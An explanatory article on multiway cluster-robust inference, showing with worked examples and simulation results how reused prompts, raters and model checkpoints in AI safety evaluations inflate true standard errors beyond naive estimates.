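# Multiway cluster-robust inference for safety evaluations that reuse prompts, raters and model checkpoints

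## Why are the observations in a safety evaluation not independent?

Multiway cluster-robust inference is a statistical method for working out how precise an estimate is when its observations share several overlapping sources of error. It comes from economics, where two workers' wages may move together because they live in the same state or work in the same industry. Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller gave the method its usual form in 2011.

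Safety evaluations of AI models produce data with much the same structure. An evaluator sends prompts to a model, and raters, who may be people or other language models (usually called judges), score the responses for harm. The aim is often to test whether an intervention, such as a new system prompt, a filter or a different training method, makes responses less harmful than under a control condition. Good prompts and trained raters are expensive, so evaluators reuse them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy. The winning method was the best of roughly 150, all scored on the same benchmarks with the same target model.

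Two scores that share a prompt, a rater or a model tend to err in the same direction, so the second adds less information than the first. The usual formulas for uncertainty assume it adds just as much.

### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has 200 prompts, 8 raters and 4 checkpoints (saved sets of model weights). Every checkpoint answers every prompt once under the control condition and once under each of 12 interventions, and every rater scores every response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). To test one intervention, the evaluator subtracts the control response's score from the treated response's score for each combination of prompt, rater and checkpoint. This gives 200 × 8 × 4 = 6,400 differences, and their average is the estimated effect. A "point" below means 0.01 on the harm scale.

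Prompts, raters and checkpoints are *crossed* in these evaluations because their levels occur in combination. *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, includes a crossed part in which 123 raters rated each of 350 conversations. Factors are *nested* when each level of one occurs within only one level of the other. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how judges react to the wording of their instructions, 25 judge checkpoints are nested within eight vendors because each judge belongs to a single vendor.

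If we repeated the evaluation with other prompts, raters and checkpoints, the average would be different. Its *standard error* is its standard deviation over such hypothetical repetitions. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, and about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true effect. For N independent observations with standard deviation σ, the standard error of their average is σ/√N.

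Now write each difference as a sum:

difference = true effect + prompt error + rater error + checkpoint error + remainder

The prompt error is there because the intervention works better on some prompts than on others. A rater error arises if, say, one rater has a soft spot for the cautious phrasing that the intervention produces, and a checkpoint error if one checkpoint follows the new system prompt more closely than its siblings do. Let the standard deviations be 0.20 for prompts, 0.05 for raters, 0.05 for checkpoints and 0.50 for the remainder, with all the errors independent of each other. (A real evaluation would also have errors that belong to a pair of factors. All eight raters read the same response from a given checkpoint to a given prompt, so one odd response moves eight scores. The example leaves these out.)

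Variances add, so a single difference has variance 0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.25 = 0.295 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Dividing by √6,400 = 80 gives a standard error of 0.0068, or about 0.7 points. If the estimated effect were −4 points, the interval would run from −5.3 to −2.7, which would look like a clear success.

### The design effect

A *cluster* is the set of all observations that share one prompt, one rater or one checkpoint. Each prompt's cluster holds 8 × 4 = 32 differences, which all contain the same prompt error. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) starts from the simplest model of such data, the random-effects model, in which every observation is the sum of a shock shared by the whole cluster and independent noise. In this model, ρ is the variance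 of the shared shock divided by the total variance, which for prompts is 0.04/0.295, or 0.136.

How much does this inflate the standard error? Suppose N observations fall into clusters of m each, every observation has variance σ², and two observations have correlation ρ if they share a cluster and zero otherwise. The sum over one cluster then contains m variances of size σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ², so the variance of that sum is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. There are N/m independent clusters. Adding up their variances and dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

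(σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in front of the bracket is the variance for independent data. The bracket is the *design effect*, which economists call the Moulton factor. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the design effect to the survey statistician Kish. For the prompts, it is 1 + 31 × 0.136 = 5.2. This multiplies the standard error by the square root of 5.2, about 2.3, raising it from 0.7 points to about 1.5.

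Because ρ multiplies m − 1, even a small correlation can make the default standard errors far too small when clusters are large. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) describes Moulton's example, a regression of earnings on state-level variables for 18,946 people in 49 state clusters. Errors within a state had a correlation of only 0.032, but the average state contributed 387 people, so the design effect was 13.3 and the corrected standard errors were 3.7 times the default ones.

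Like Moulton's states, the checkpoints in the running example have a small ρ but large clusters. Their ρ is 0.0025/0.295, less than 0.01, which is easy to overlook in the raw scores. But each checkpoint's cluster holds 1,600 differences, so the design effect for checkpoints alone is about 14.6, nearly three times that for prompts.

### One-way clustering, and what it misses

The design effect requires a value for ρ and assumes that it is the same for every pair in a cluster. One-way cluster-robust standard errors require neither the value nor the assumption. To estimate the variance of an average, we subtract the overall average from each observation to get its residual, add up the residuals within each cluster, square each cluster's total, sum the squares and divide by N². The standard error is the square root of this variance. (Software usually adds a small correction for the number of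 clusters.) Each squared total includes the product of every pair of residuals in the cluster, so the standard error grows when those residuals tend to share a sign. When they are unrelated, the cross-products roughly cancel and the standard error is close to the one calculated by assuming independence.

Cameron and Miller explain that including every pair of observations, even those from different clusters, would always make the variance estimate zero, because residuals sum to zero by construction. The analyst therefore has to assume in advance that most pairs are uncorrelated. The key assumption, according to MacKinnon and colleagues, is that errors may correlate in any pattern within a cluster but not across clusters. The method also needs many clusters, because each cluster's squared total is a very poor estimate by itself and becomes usable only when averaged with the others.

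Clustering on prompts assumes that differences with different prompts are uncorrelated, and that assumption fails here. Each of the 6,400 differences shares its prompt with 31 others, and the calculation includes those pairs. Each also shares a rater, a checkpoint or both with another 2,189 differences that have different prompts, but the calculation sets all of those correlations to zero.

The average difference for one prompt contains that prompt's own error, the average of the eight rater errors and the average of the four checkpoint errors. Every prompt is paired with every rater and checkpoint, so the last two averages are the same for all 200 prompts, and the overall average contains them too. Subtracting the overall average therefore removes them from the residuals. If the four checkpoints happened to make the intervention look 10 points better than it is, the estimate would be off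 by 10 points, but the residuals and the standard error would not change.

The true standard error follows from dividing each variance by the number of independent draws behind it:

0.04/200 + 0.0025/8 + 0.0025/4 + 0.25/6,400 = 0.00118

The square root is 0.034, or 3.4 points. More than half of the variance comes from the four checkpoints. Writing more prompts hardly helps: with an unlimited supply, the standard error would still be 3.1 points. (This is the truth for a claim about raters and checkpoints in general, of which these are a sample. A claim about these four checkpoints alone carries less uncertainty.)

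The table compares the three calculations. Its last column gives the probability that an intervention with no effect appears statistically significant at the 5% level, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Calculation | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around an estimate of −4 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,400 differences independent | 0.7 | −5.3 to −2.7 | 70% |
| Clustered on prompts | 1.5 | −7.0 to −1.0 | 38% |
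| True value | 3.4 | −10.7 to +2.7 | 5% |

An evaluator who carefully clusters only by prompt would still report more than a third of interventions that do nothing as having real effects.

The example's rater and checkpoint errors are invented, but researchers have measured errors of this kind. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept six models' responses to 400 test requests fixed and had a single judge model score them under 12 differently worded instructions. The measured rate of harmful responses for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points. Zhang resampled the requests to get an interval of 20.4 to 28.7 points for that swing. An interval computed the same way for the score from any one wording would not account for the variation between wordings.

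Checkpoints can differ for equally slight reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tested them with the same 440 prompts and the same judge. The seed made the most difference for a small Llama model after four passes through the data, which had a harm score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

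Those are errors in the level of a score, and only part of such an error cancels when the treated and control responses share a rater and a checkpoint. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that makes clinical models check whether they have enough evidence before they answer. Across 300 paired items on each of four models, unsafe overconfident answers fell by 24.7 points (interval 21.8 to 27.7). A second judge scored the same responses and found a fall of 13.1 points, far outside that interval. By model, the fall ranged from 6.3 to 43.0 points. If the four models are treated as a random sample of models, the spread between them implies a standard error of about 7.8 points, compared with about 1.5 for the published interval. Afrasyab states that the headline estimate is conditional on the first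 judge, so the interval isn't wrong, but it applies more narrowly than many readers will assume.

### Clustering in language-model evaluation

In language-model evaluation, correcting for shared errors starts with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024; Evan Miller of Anthropic, not the economist Douglas Miller). Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and recommends reporting a standard error with every score, clustered when the questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 and the naive one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Solving the design-effect formula for the intraclass correlation on MGSM gives about 0.28. On RACE-H, with only three or four questions per passage,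 the ratio was 1.10.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller also recommends pairing, which means computing the standard error from the question-by-question differences. This usually makes the standard error smaller, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Pairing can be combined with clustering by applying the one-way formula above to the differences instead of the scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the paper, advises clustering on the unit of randomization, for example the passage of text.

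All of this covers only one clustering factor. That is a fair choice for a benchmark with an answer key, where no rater's judgment enters the score and the claim concerns one particular model or pair of models. It isn't enough for a safety evaluation with raters and several checkpoints. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, observes that Miller's tools also handle at most two models and extends them to any number, but the extension still treats only questions and groups of questions as random. An older exception is *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of language models that differ in their training seeds. It came with a bootstrap procedure that accounts jointly for randomness in the seeds and test examples, but not in the raters.

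Common software has the same limit. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its Inspect evaluation framework, describes a clustered standard error that takes a single cluster variable. An evaluator with three crossed factors then has to choose one, and in the running example no single choice is adequate. Clustering on raters gives a standard error of about 1.9 points on average and clustering on checkpoints about 2.6, both well short of 3.4. The estimator of Cameron, Gelbach and Miller avoids the choice by counting every pair of observations that shares a prompt, a rater or a checkpoint.

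## How does the Cameron–Gelbach–Miller correction handle three shared factors?

One-way clustering keeps the product of two residuals only if they come from the same cluster. The Cameron–Gelbach–Miller (*CGM*) estimator extends this method to several crossed factors.

### The assumption

*Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2011) starts from the regression yᵢ = xᵢ′β + uᵢ, where yᵢ is the outcome of observation i, xᵢ holds its explanatory variables, β holds the coefficients and uᵢ is the error. The running example estimates an average, which is a regression where xᵢ is always 1. In it, yᵢ is one of the 6,400 differences, β is the true effect, and uᵢ is the sum of the prompt, rater and checkpoint errors and the remainder.

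With three factors, the assumption is that for any two different observations i and j,

E[uᵢuⱼ | xᵢ, xⱼ] = 0 unless i and j share a prompt, a rater or a checkpoint.

The left-hand side is the covariance of the two errors, given the explanatory variables. If the observations share a cluster, this covariance can take any value, including a negative one, and can be large for one rater and small for another. The errors also don't need the simple additive form they have in the running example. One odd response is allowed to move all eight raters' scores, because those scores share a prompt and a checkpoint.

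The assumption rules out any correlation between observations with no cluster in common, even if their prompts are near-paraphrases of each other. Economists have related estimators for time series and spatial data that let correlation fade with distance, but Cameron and colleagues explain that these don't suit a shock common to a whole cluster. For example, a rater's leniency is the same on the first prompt and the two-hundredth, so the correlation it causes doesn't fade. The analyst also has to supply the factors, because Cameron and colleagues knew of no systematic way to find them from the data.

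### From pairs to a variance

The error of an average is the sum of all the uᵢ divided by N. Its variance is therefore the sum of E[uᵢuⱼ] over all pairs, divided by N². The assumption sets many of these terms to zero, and residuals (written ûᵢ) stand in for the unknown errors in the rest:

V = (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ûᵢûⱼ × 1[i and j share any cluster]

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each observation shares every cluster with itself, so the sum includes all the squared residuals.

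For a regression with several coefficients, the double sum becomes a matrix B, which adds up xᵢxⱼ′ûᵢûⱼ over the same pairs. The variance is then

V = (X′X)⁻¹ B (X′X)⁻¹

where X has one row of explanatory variables per observation. Statisticians call this a *sandwich estimator* because B lies between two copies of the same matrix. For an average, X′X is just N, which gives the first formula again.

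In the running example, each difference shares at least one cluster with 2,221 of the 6,400 differences (counting itself), so the estimator keeps 35% of all products, compared with 0.5% when clustering on prompts alone. Like one-way clustering, the method works only if it discards most of them. Cameron and colleagues calculate that with D crossed factors of G clusters each, it keeps roughly D/G of the products. Their rule of thumb is that D-way clustering needs D times as many clusters per factor as one-way clustering.

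### Two factors

Checking every pair directly is possible, but there is a shortcut. Take prompts and raters only. Add up the products from pairs that share a prompt, then those from pairs that share a rater. Pairs that share both are now in the total twice, so subtract them once:

V = V(prompt) + V(rater) − V(prompt and rater)

Each term is an ordinary one-way clustered variance. The last term treats each prompt-rater pair as its own cluster. Software that accepts only one cluster variable can therefore do the calculation in three runs.

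Here is a complete example with three prompts and two raters. The entries are deviations from the overall average.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Total | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The squared prompt totals sum to 16 + 0 + 16 = 32 and the squared rater totals to 9 + 9 = 18. Each combination of prompt and rater holds one score, so the third term is the sum of the squared entries, 22. With N = 6, the variance is

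(32 + 18 − 22)/36 = 0.78

and the standard error is 0.88. Without clustering, the variance would be 22/36 and the standard error 0.78.

Clustering on prompts alone would give √(32/36) = 0.94, which is larger than the two-way figure because pairs that share a rater but not a prompt contribute −4 to the sum. Adding a second factor also lowered a standard error when Cameron and colleagues reanalysed a study of wages and injury risk among 5,960 men in 211 industries and 387 occupations. For the coefficient on the occupation's injury rate, the standard error fell slightly, from 0.363 with clustering on occupation to 0.357 with clustering on both industry and occupation. For the industry's injury rate, it rose from 0.643 with clustering on industry to 0.702 with clustering on both.

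Leaving out the subtraction can double the variance estimate. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, consider data with no clustering. All three terms then estimate the true variance, so the correct formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 times that variance, while the sum of the first two terms gives twice that.

MacKinnon and colleagues credit three groups with independently proposing the two-way formula, including Thompson (2009), whose finance paper *Simple Formulas for Standard Errors that Cluster by Both Firm and Time* appeared in final form in 2011. Thompson's panels have one observation per firm and period, so the term to subtract is the usual variance for independent observations, as in the small table above. Thompson adds that if a panel has far more firms than periods, clustering on the period alone usually removes most of the bias. The running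 example has the same imbalance, with 200 prompts and 4 checkpoints, and clustering on checkpoints again comes closer to the truth than clustering on prompts.

### Three factors

With three factors, the same reasoning leads to seven terms. Write P for prompt, R for rater and C for checkpoint:

V = V(P) + V(R) + V(C) − V(PR) − V(PC) − V(RC) + V(PRC)

V(PR) groups observations into clusters that share both a prompt and a rater, and V(PRC) groups them into clusters that share a prompt, a rater and a checkpoint. The table shows how many times the formula counts a given pair of observations.

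| Factors the pair shares | One-factor terms | Two-factor terms | Three-factor term | Net count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

For example, a pair that shares only its prompt and rater is counted in both V(P) and V(R), so subtracting V(PR) leaves it counted once. A pair that shares all three factors is added three times and subtracted three times, so the last term adds it back. This is the inclusion–exclusion principle for counting the members of overlapping sets, and it makes the seven-term formula identical to the direct sum over pairs in every sample.

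D factors require 2ᴰ − 1 terms, so a fourth factor would bring the number to 15. *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008), a working-paper version of the article, says that the direct sum may be quicker when D is large.

### Small-sample factors

Residuals are smaller than the true errors on average, because the fitted average has already absorbed part of each error. Clustered variances are therefore too small, and most software multiplies them by

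G/(G − 1) × (N − 1)/(N − K)

where G is the number of clusters and K the number of coefficients. For an average, K is 1 and only the first fraction matters. Cameron and colleagues apply the factor to each term separately, using that term's own number of clusters. In the table of three prompts and two raters, the factors are 3/2 for prompts, 2 for raters and 6/5 for the six combinations. The variance becomes (48 + 36 − 26.4)/36 = 1.6 and the standard error 1.26, up from 0.88. They also mention a simpler option, which multiplies the whole estimate by the factor for the smallest number of clusters. That gives 1.25 here.

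In the running example, the factor is 1.005 for prompts, 1.14 for raters and 1.33 for checkpoints. The next table gives the average value of each corrected term over many repetitions of the evaluation.

| Cluster on | Sign | Average variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | + | 2.4 |
| Rater | + | 3.5 |
| Checkpoint | + | 6.6 |
| Prompt and rater | − | 0.7 |
| Prompt and checkpoint | − | 0.9 |
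| Rater and checkpoint | − | 1.7 |
| All three | + | 0.5 |
| Total | | 9.7 |

The square root of 9.7 gives a standard error of 3.1 points, which is much closer to the true 3.4 than any one-way calculation. Without the small-sample factors, it would be 2.8. The estimate is still too low because these factors restore only part of the variation lost in the residuals. The estimate from a single evaluation can also differ widely from 3.1, because its largest term is computed from only four checkpoint totals.

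### Nested factors

The formula simplifies when one factor is nested within another. Suppose an evaluator uses several judge models from each of several vendors and clusters on both judge and vendor. Two scores from the same judge always come from the same vendor, so clustering on the combination of judge and vendor is the same as clustering on judge. The two-way formula becomes

V(judge) + V(vendor) − V(judge) = V(vendor)

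and the judge terms cancel exactly. Clustering on the higher level therefore takes care of the lower one, at the price of fewer clusters. With the 25 judges from eight vendors in *JudgeSense*, the estimate would rest on eight totals instead of 25.

### Why the variance can come out negative

A one-way clustered variance is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. The CGM estimator subtracts some sums of squares from others, so it can. Take two prompts and two raters with these deviations:

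| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt and rater totals are all zero, and the squared entries sum to 4. The variance estimate is (0 + 0 − 4)/16 = −0.25, which has no real square root and so gives no standard error.

In this table, the prompts do not differ on average and neither do the raters. All the variation lies in the combinations of prompt and rater, because the two raters disagree about which prompt the intervention helps with. Any two scores that share a prompt or a rater have opposite signs, so their products are negative and outweigh the squares. The estimator drops the positive products from the diagonal pairs, which share neither.

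Such a pattern can arise by chance. If the four scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the formula would give a negative variance 29% of the time, or 18% with the small-sample factors, which enlarge the added terms more than the subtracted one. Cameron and colleagues have found that negative variances are infrequent and arise mainly when there are very few clusters and no real need to cluster on more than one factor. They suggest using the largest one-way standard error instead, but in this table both one-way standard errors are zero.

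A variance estimate just above zero is more dangerous than a negative one because it is easier to miss. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the subtracted term may be only slightly smaller than the sum of the others. The standard error is then tiny, and an unimportant effect can look overwhelmingly significant.

### Binary harm labels

Many evaluations label each response as harmful or harmless instead of scoring it on a scale. The usual model for such data is logistic regression, in which the log-odds of a harmful label depend on the explanatory variables, such as whether the response came from the intervention or the control condition. The CGM estimator carries over with two changes to the sandwich. In the middle matrix B, where the linear regression used ûᵢxᵢ, the logistic regression uses

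hᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and pᵢ is the probability of harm that the fitted model predicts. B adds up hᵢhⱼ′ over the pairs that share a cluster. In the outer matrices, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢ′ replaces X′X. The addition and subtraction of one-way terms work as before.

The third independent derivation, for this kind of model, came from epidemiology. Miglioretti and Heagerty (2006) also give the seven-term formula in *Marginal Modeling of Nonnested Multilevel Data using Standard Software*. They fit the same regression once per term, changing only the variable that identifies the clusters. Every fit gives the same coefficients, but their variances differ.

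These coefficients describe the population as a whole. An odds ratio of 0.5 would mean that the intervention halves the odds of a harmful label across all prompts, raters and checkpoints together, which differs from halving the odds for each prompt. Cameron and colleagues illustrate the difference with probit regression, which is closely related to logistic regression. If each cluster has its own normally distributed error with variance σ², the population coefficient equals the within-cluster coefficient divided by √(1 + σ²), so it is about 29% smaller when σ = 1. Clustering the standard errors does not change which coefficient the regression estimates.

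Miglioretti and Heagerty's application closely resembles a safety evaluation. They analyzed 62,226 screening mammograms that radiologists had flagged for further tests, from 57,015 women, 169 radiologists and 56 facilities. The factors were crossed because many radiologists worked at more than one facility. A logistic regression estimated how the chance that a flagged mammogram really indicated cancer depended on the woman, the radiologist and the facility. The odds ratio was 0.79 for facilities with few rural patients compared with those with mostly rural patients. Its 95% interval was 0.64 to 0.97 when all mammograms were treated as independent, but 0.54 to 1.15 with three-way clustering, so the difference was no longer statistically significant. Clustering on women hardly changed any interval, probably because most women contributed only one mammogram.

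They also tested the two-way version on simulated binary data from 20 or 30 healthcare providers and 50 or 80 neighbourhoods. Its 95% intervals contained the true coefficient in 93% to 96% of samples. Clustering on the wrong factor did much worse. With 30 providers and 50 neighbourhoods, intervals clustered on providers contained the true coefficient of a neighbourhood characteristic only 44% of the time.

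### How well does it work in simulations?

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller tested the estimator using an invented law and real survey data on the earnings of 1,358,623 employed American women from 1979 to 1999, covering 50 states and 21 years. In each of 1,000 simulations, they randomly assigned the law to some state-year combinations, with the assignments correlated within states and, more weakly, within years. They then tested whether the law affected earnings. Since the law did not exist, a sound test at the 5% level should find an effect in 5% of the simulations.

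The published article has a revised version that runs 2,000 simulations, generates the law differently and adds a shock to wages. The table shows how often each method found an effect.

| Standard errors | 2008 working paper | 2011 article |
|---|---|---|
| All women independent | 93% | 92% |
| Clustered on state-year combinations | 31% | 20% |
| Clustered on state | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Clustered on year | 17.6% | 10.2% |
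| Clustered on state and year | 8.9% | 7.2% |

In a safety evaluation, the equivalent of the fake law is an intervention that does nothing. Two-way clustering removes most of the false positives but not all of them. Cameron and colleagues attribute part of the remaining excess to the critical value of 1.96, which is too small when one factor has only 21 clusters. Two-way clustering also did worse than clustering on state-year combinations when the 2008 regression included a separate intercept for every state and every year, rejecting the null hypothesis 10.2% of the time compared with 6.1%.

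The other set of simulations, from the 2008 working paper, shows how performance depends on the number of clusters. These simulations used square arrays from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100, with one observation for each combination of the two factors. Each error was the sum of a shock for the first factor, a shock for the second and independent noise, all with variance 1, so two errors that shared one cluster had a correlation of one third. The table gives rejection rates at the 5% level for a true hypothesis about a variable that was correlated within clusters of the second factor.

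| Array | Independent | Clustered on first factor only | Two-way | Two-way, t critical values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 23.7% | 33.2% | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 32.3% | 42.7% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| 50 × 50 | 50.4% | 58.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 100 × 100 | 60.4% | 67.9% | 5.3% | 5.1% |

The first two methods get worse with more data, because the clusters grow with the array and the ignored correlations accumulate. The two-way method improves towards 5%. The last column replaces 1.96 with a critical value from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the smaller number of clusters minus one. For ten clusters that value is 2.26, which helps but is not enough.

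A method that assumed the correct random-effects model did better here. It estimated the variances of the shocks and calculated the standard error from them, and it rejected 6.6% of the time even in the 10 by 10 array. It lost this advantage in the 2011 article, where the variance of the noise changed with the explanatory variables, which the random-effects model does not allow. In the 100 by 100 array, it then rejected 9.6% and 9.0% of the time for the two coefficients, compared with 6.4% and 6.9% for two-way clustering.

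Two-way clustering can also reject too often when it is unnecessary. With completely independent data in a 10 by 10 array, it rejected 13.3% and 14.9% of the time for the two coefficients in the working paper, while the ordinary method stayed near 5%. Thompson found the two-way formula reliable from about 25 firms and 25 periods upwards. All of these simulations used two factors, and Cameron and colleagues' arrays had at least ten clusters in each, so they don't show how the seven-term formula behaves with eight raters and four checkpoints.

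## Which shared factors belong in the correction, and what counts as one cluster?

The choice of factors for the CGM formula depends on the *estimand*, the exact quantity to be estimated, including the population it refers to. A factor is *fixed* if the claim concerns only the levels tested, and *random* if those levels represent a wider population.

Suppose a company runs the four checkpoints of the running example and wants to know how much a system prompt reduces harm on those four. If one checkpoint follows the system prompt unusually closely, that is part of the effect the company wants to measure. Anyone repeating the evaluation would use the same four checkpoints, so the checkpoints' average error would be the same every time and add nothing to the standard error. But if the company wants to know how well the system prompt will work on similar models in future, the four are a sample,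 and the result would have differed with another four.

The same 6,400 differences therefore have several standard errors, each correct for a different claim:

| The claim concerns | Random factors | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| These prompts, raters and checkpoints | None | 0.6 | −5.2 to −2.8 |
| Prompts like these, with these raters and checkpoints | Prompts | 1.5 | −7.0 to −1.0 |
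| Prompts and raters like these, on these checkpoints | Prompts, raters | 2.3 | −8.6 to +0.6 |
| Prompts, raters and checkpoints like these | All three | 3.4 | −10.7 to +2.7 |

Clustering on prompts alone had a 38% false positive rate for the claim in the last row, but it is the right calculation for the claim in the second row.

### Prompts

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the set of questions in the benchmark, which are treated as fixed. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those, so questions are treated as random.

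Suppose a model always answers 100 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and answers each of the others correctly half the time, so its accuracy is 75% on average. If we ask each question once, the standard error is 2.5 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.1 points for generalized accuracy. If we ask each question ten times, they fall to 0.8 and 1.9. Asking each question more times would bring the first as close to zero as we like, but the second can't go below 1.8 without more questions.

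The usual formula for independent observations, σ/√N, gives a standard error of 3.1 points for single answers, which is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, shows the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than valid intervals for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A mixed model, which is a regression with random effects, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy but needs more assumptions about the data.

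A fixed set of prompts makes sense for a regression test, where a developer checks that a new release does no worse than the old one on an agreed list. Most safety claims extend beyond the prompts tested. For example, an evaluator who reports that a filter blocks jailbreaks is also making a claim about jailbreaks other than the 200 in the test.

Psychologists had this argument about language experiments half a century ago. Researchers often treated their subjects as a random sample but the few dozen words or sentences as fixed, then drew conclusions about language in general. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Forster and Dickinson later simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that treating only one of the two factors as random could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended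 rate of false positives.

One of Clark's remedies, a statistic called min F′, is a close relative of two-way clustering. It combines the F statistic from an analysis with random subjects, F₁, and the one from an analysis with random items, F₂:

1/min F′ = 1/F₁ + 1/F₂

For a comparison of two conditions, each F is the squared effect divided by its estimated variance, so min F′ is the squared effect divided by the sum of the two variances. That sum is the CGM calculation without the subtraction. Forster and Dickinson found min F′ very conservative when items differed little or when the effect varied little between subjects, which fits the earlier result that omitting the subtraction can double the variance.

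Responses are random even when the prompts are fixed. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends the fixed-effect criticism to prompting studies that take one generated response as typical of its prompt. Clustering on prompts already covers this variation, because all scores of one response share a prompt. If the prompts are fixed, the response becomes the cluster, since all eight raters read the same text. The evaluator then needs several responses to each prompt to measure how much they vary.

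### Raters and checkpoints

Raters are fixed when their judgment defines the outcome. For example, if a company's policy team decides what counts as harmful, and the claim is that this team finds fewer violations, another team's opinion is irrelevant. But if the claim is that trained annotators would judge the responses less harmful than before, the eight raters are a sample of such annotators.

Judge models are harder to classify, because evaluators choose them for quality, price or availability. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested nine prompting strategies on four open-weight judges, across 27 languages and four tasks. The interaction between judge and strategy was larger than the main effect of strategy, so a strategy's effect varied more from judge to judge than the strategies differed on average. The paper warns that its findings may not carry over to closed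 models. It also advises validating a prompt for the particular judge that will use it, which treats the judges as fixed.

Some would go further and object that deliberately chosen judges or models can never be random. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if we drew the sample again, but nobody drew these four judges from a larger population. There is no list of all judges, and new ones appear every month. On this view, a standard error that treats them as random is meaningless.

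*The generalizability crisis*, a critique of statistics in psychology, argues that a statistical model and the verbal claim it supports must refer to the same set of hypothetical observations. Psychologists routinely model their subjects as random but seldom model stimuli, tasks or research sites that way, although they clearly intend to generalize over those too. By the same standard, "the filter reduces harm" is a claim about more than four judges, and an analysis that treats the judges as fixed doesn't support it.

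The objection would apply equally to prompts, since red teams write them rather than draw them from a list, yet few evaluators conclude that error bars over prompts are meaningless. The objection is right that calling a factor random doesn't make its levels representative. If an evaluator picked four judges because they agreed with each other, their spread will understate how much other judges would differ. An evaluator who accepts the objection can still report a valid result by naming the judges in the claim and giving the effect for each, but the objection doesn't justify attaching a narrow interval to a claim about judges in general.

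Checkpoints can also be treated as fixed or random. Four deployed checkpoints can be fixed if the decision concerns only those four. If a paper uses them to recommend a system prompt to other developers, they are random, however they were chosen.

### Sampling and assignment

The CGM assumption is about errors that correlate within clusters. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, ask why economists then cluster by state but not by gender, since outcomes may correlate within either. Their answer is a *design-based* view, in which uncertainty comes only from how units entered the sample and how they received the treatment. There are two reasons to cluster:

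- *Cluster sampling*: the data contain only some of the clusters in the population of interest.
- *Cluster assignment*: units in the same cluster tend to receive the same treatment.

If neither applies, correlation within clusters is no reason to adjust. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in the first version of the article, showed this with a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 equal clusters. The treatment had an effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They assigned treatment to each person by the equivalent of a coin toss, then sampled 1% of the people at random. The clustered standard error was 0.100, about what we would expect if each repetition drew 100 new clusters. But every sample contained people from all 100 clusters, so the estimate varied much less than the clustered standard error implied. Intervals that ignored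 the clusters were accurate, while clustered intervals were far too wide.

The need to cluster is a matter of degree when the data include a sizeable share of the clusters. Let q be the share of the population's clusters that enter the sample. In large samples, Abadie and colleagues show that

true variance = q × (variance if all clusters were sampled) + (1 − q) × (clustered variance)

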